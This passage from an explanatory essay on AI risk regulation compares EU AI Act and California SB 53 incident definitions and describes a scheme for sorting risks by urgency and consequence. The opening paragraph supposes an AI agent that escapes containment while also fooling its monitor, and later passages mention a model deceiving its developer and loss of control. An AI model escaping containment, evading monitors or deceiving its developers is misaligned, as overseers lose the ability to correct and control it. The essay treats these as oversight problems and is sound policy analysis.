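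Containment and monitoring may well not fail independently, because an agent skilled enough to break out is probably also good at hiding. If every attempt that beat the containment also fooled the monitor, the chance of both failing would be one in 5,000. That is ten times as high as if the failures were independent, even though each safeguard's own failure rate is the same. Reports should therefore record which safeguards failed together.

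Capability tests carry over best to long-run risks, since they can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. Rules that require conclusive evidence before action carry over worst, because conclusive evidence of a terminal event would come only with the event, which is the most extreme form of the evidence dilemma. Resilience falls somewhere between. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would help against any pathogen, whoever designed it, but it is hard to see what would make a society resilient to permanent loss of control over AI.

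### What do the laws protect?

The EU's list of serious incidents includes breaches of fundamental rights as well as deaths and damage. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A few hypothetical cases, set after the EU's duties for high-risk systems have started, show the difference.

| Event | Serious incident in the EU? | Reportable under SB 53? |
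|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool unlawfully rejects 10,000 women | Yes, as a breach of rights | No |
| Criminals use a frontier model to attack a hospital's computers; 40 patients die | Probably | Probably not, as there are too few victims and nobody lost control of the model |
| AI-run scams take $2,000 each from a million people over a year | Doubtful | No, because the $2 billion is not from a single incident |
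| People gradually stop believing genuine news footage | No | No |

SB 53 does not cover discrimination, however widespread. Other California laws prohibit it, so the omission is partly a division of labour. But a ban does not itself produce incident reports, so the state could end up with better records of deceptive models than of unfair hiring tools.

The EU's list leaves out most warnings that come before harm, such as a model deceiving its developer, which SB 53 can make reportable. Bastians and Herbosch point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows European regulators to share what they learn with their American counterparts. Sharing could fill some gaps, but only with reports that one side has received.

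SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe is also far below extinction. The 2025 collision near Washington killed 67 people, more than the law requires, and investigators learned a great deal from it. Society could survive most disasters that would just meet the law's definition, so ordinary incident learning can work for them. Much of what the law covers resembles a plane crash or a large industrial accident, though its critics and supporters both tend to describe it as concerned with the far future.

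Both approaches mostly miss accumulating harm, as the last two rows of the table suggest. They also depend on a company being able to see what its AI does. According to Matias and Zhang, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were built to operate in unconstrained environments. Thousands of small failures by such agents might together matter more than one large failure, but no frontier developer could count them.

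### How could a regulator set priorities?

Qiao and colleagues sort situations by *urgency* and *potential consequences* rather than ranking present harms against future ones. Urgency depends on whether harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

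| | Local, easily corrected consequences | Widespread, lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Contain the harm quickly, warn people and help victims (deepfake fraud, for example) | Test before release, set capability thresholds and keep the means to shut the system down (loss of control, for example) |
| Less urgent | Handle it through routine quality checks and periodic review | Monitor over the long term and adjust early (effects on jobs and education, for example) |

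The examples are illustrative, since Qiao and colleagues stress that risks of the same type can belong in different boxes and can move between them as AI changes. For example, if fraudsters learned to empty bank accounts faster than banks could respond, deepfake fraud could threaten the whole banking system and would move to the right.

Sorting risks into categories is more useful than asking whether to care about the present or the future, because each category calls for different work. A fraud team needs to act within hours, a team studying education needs years of data, and a team testing for dangerous abilities needs access to a model before its release. A regulator with all three teams could start work without first deciding which danger is worst.

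It would still have to decide how many people to put on each team, and the scheme gives little help with that. Qiao and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for either dimension. Their definition of urgency also gives weight to harm that has already happened, so a danger with no past cases ranks as urgent only if someone judges that there is little time to prevent it. Bostrom and the *Normal Technology* essay disagree about that judgement.

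A regulator could rely less on that judgement by reserving a fixed share of its budget for the top right box and reviewing the share every year. The need is greatest there because few of the countries Qiao and colleagues assessed had stable controls on deployment.
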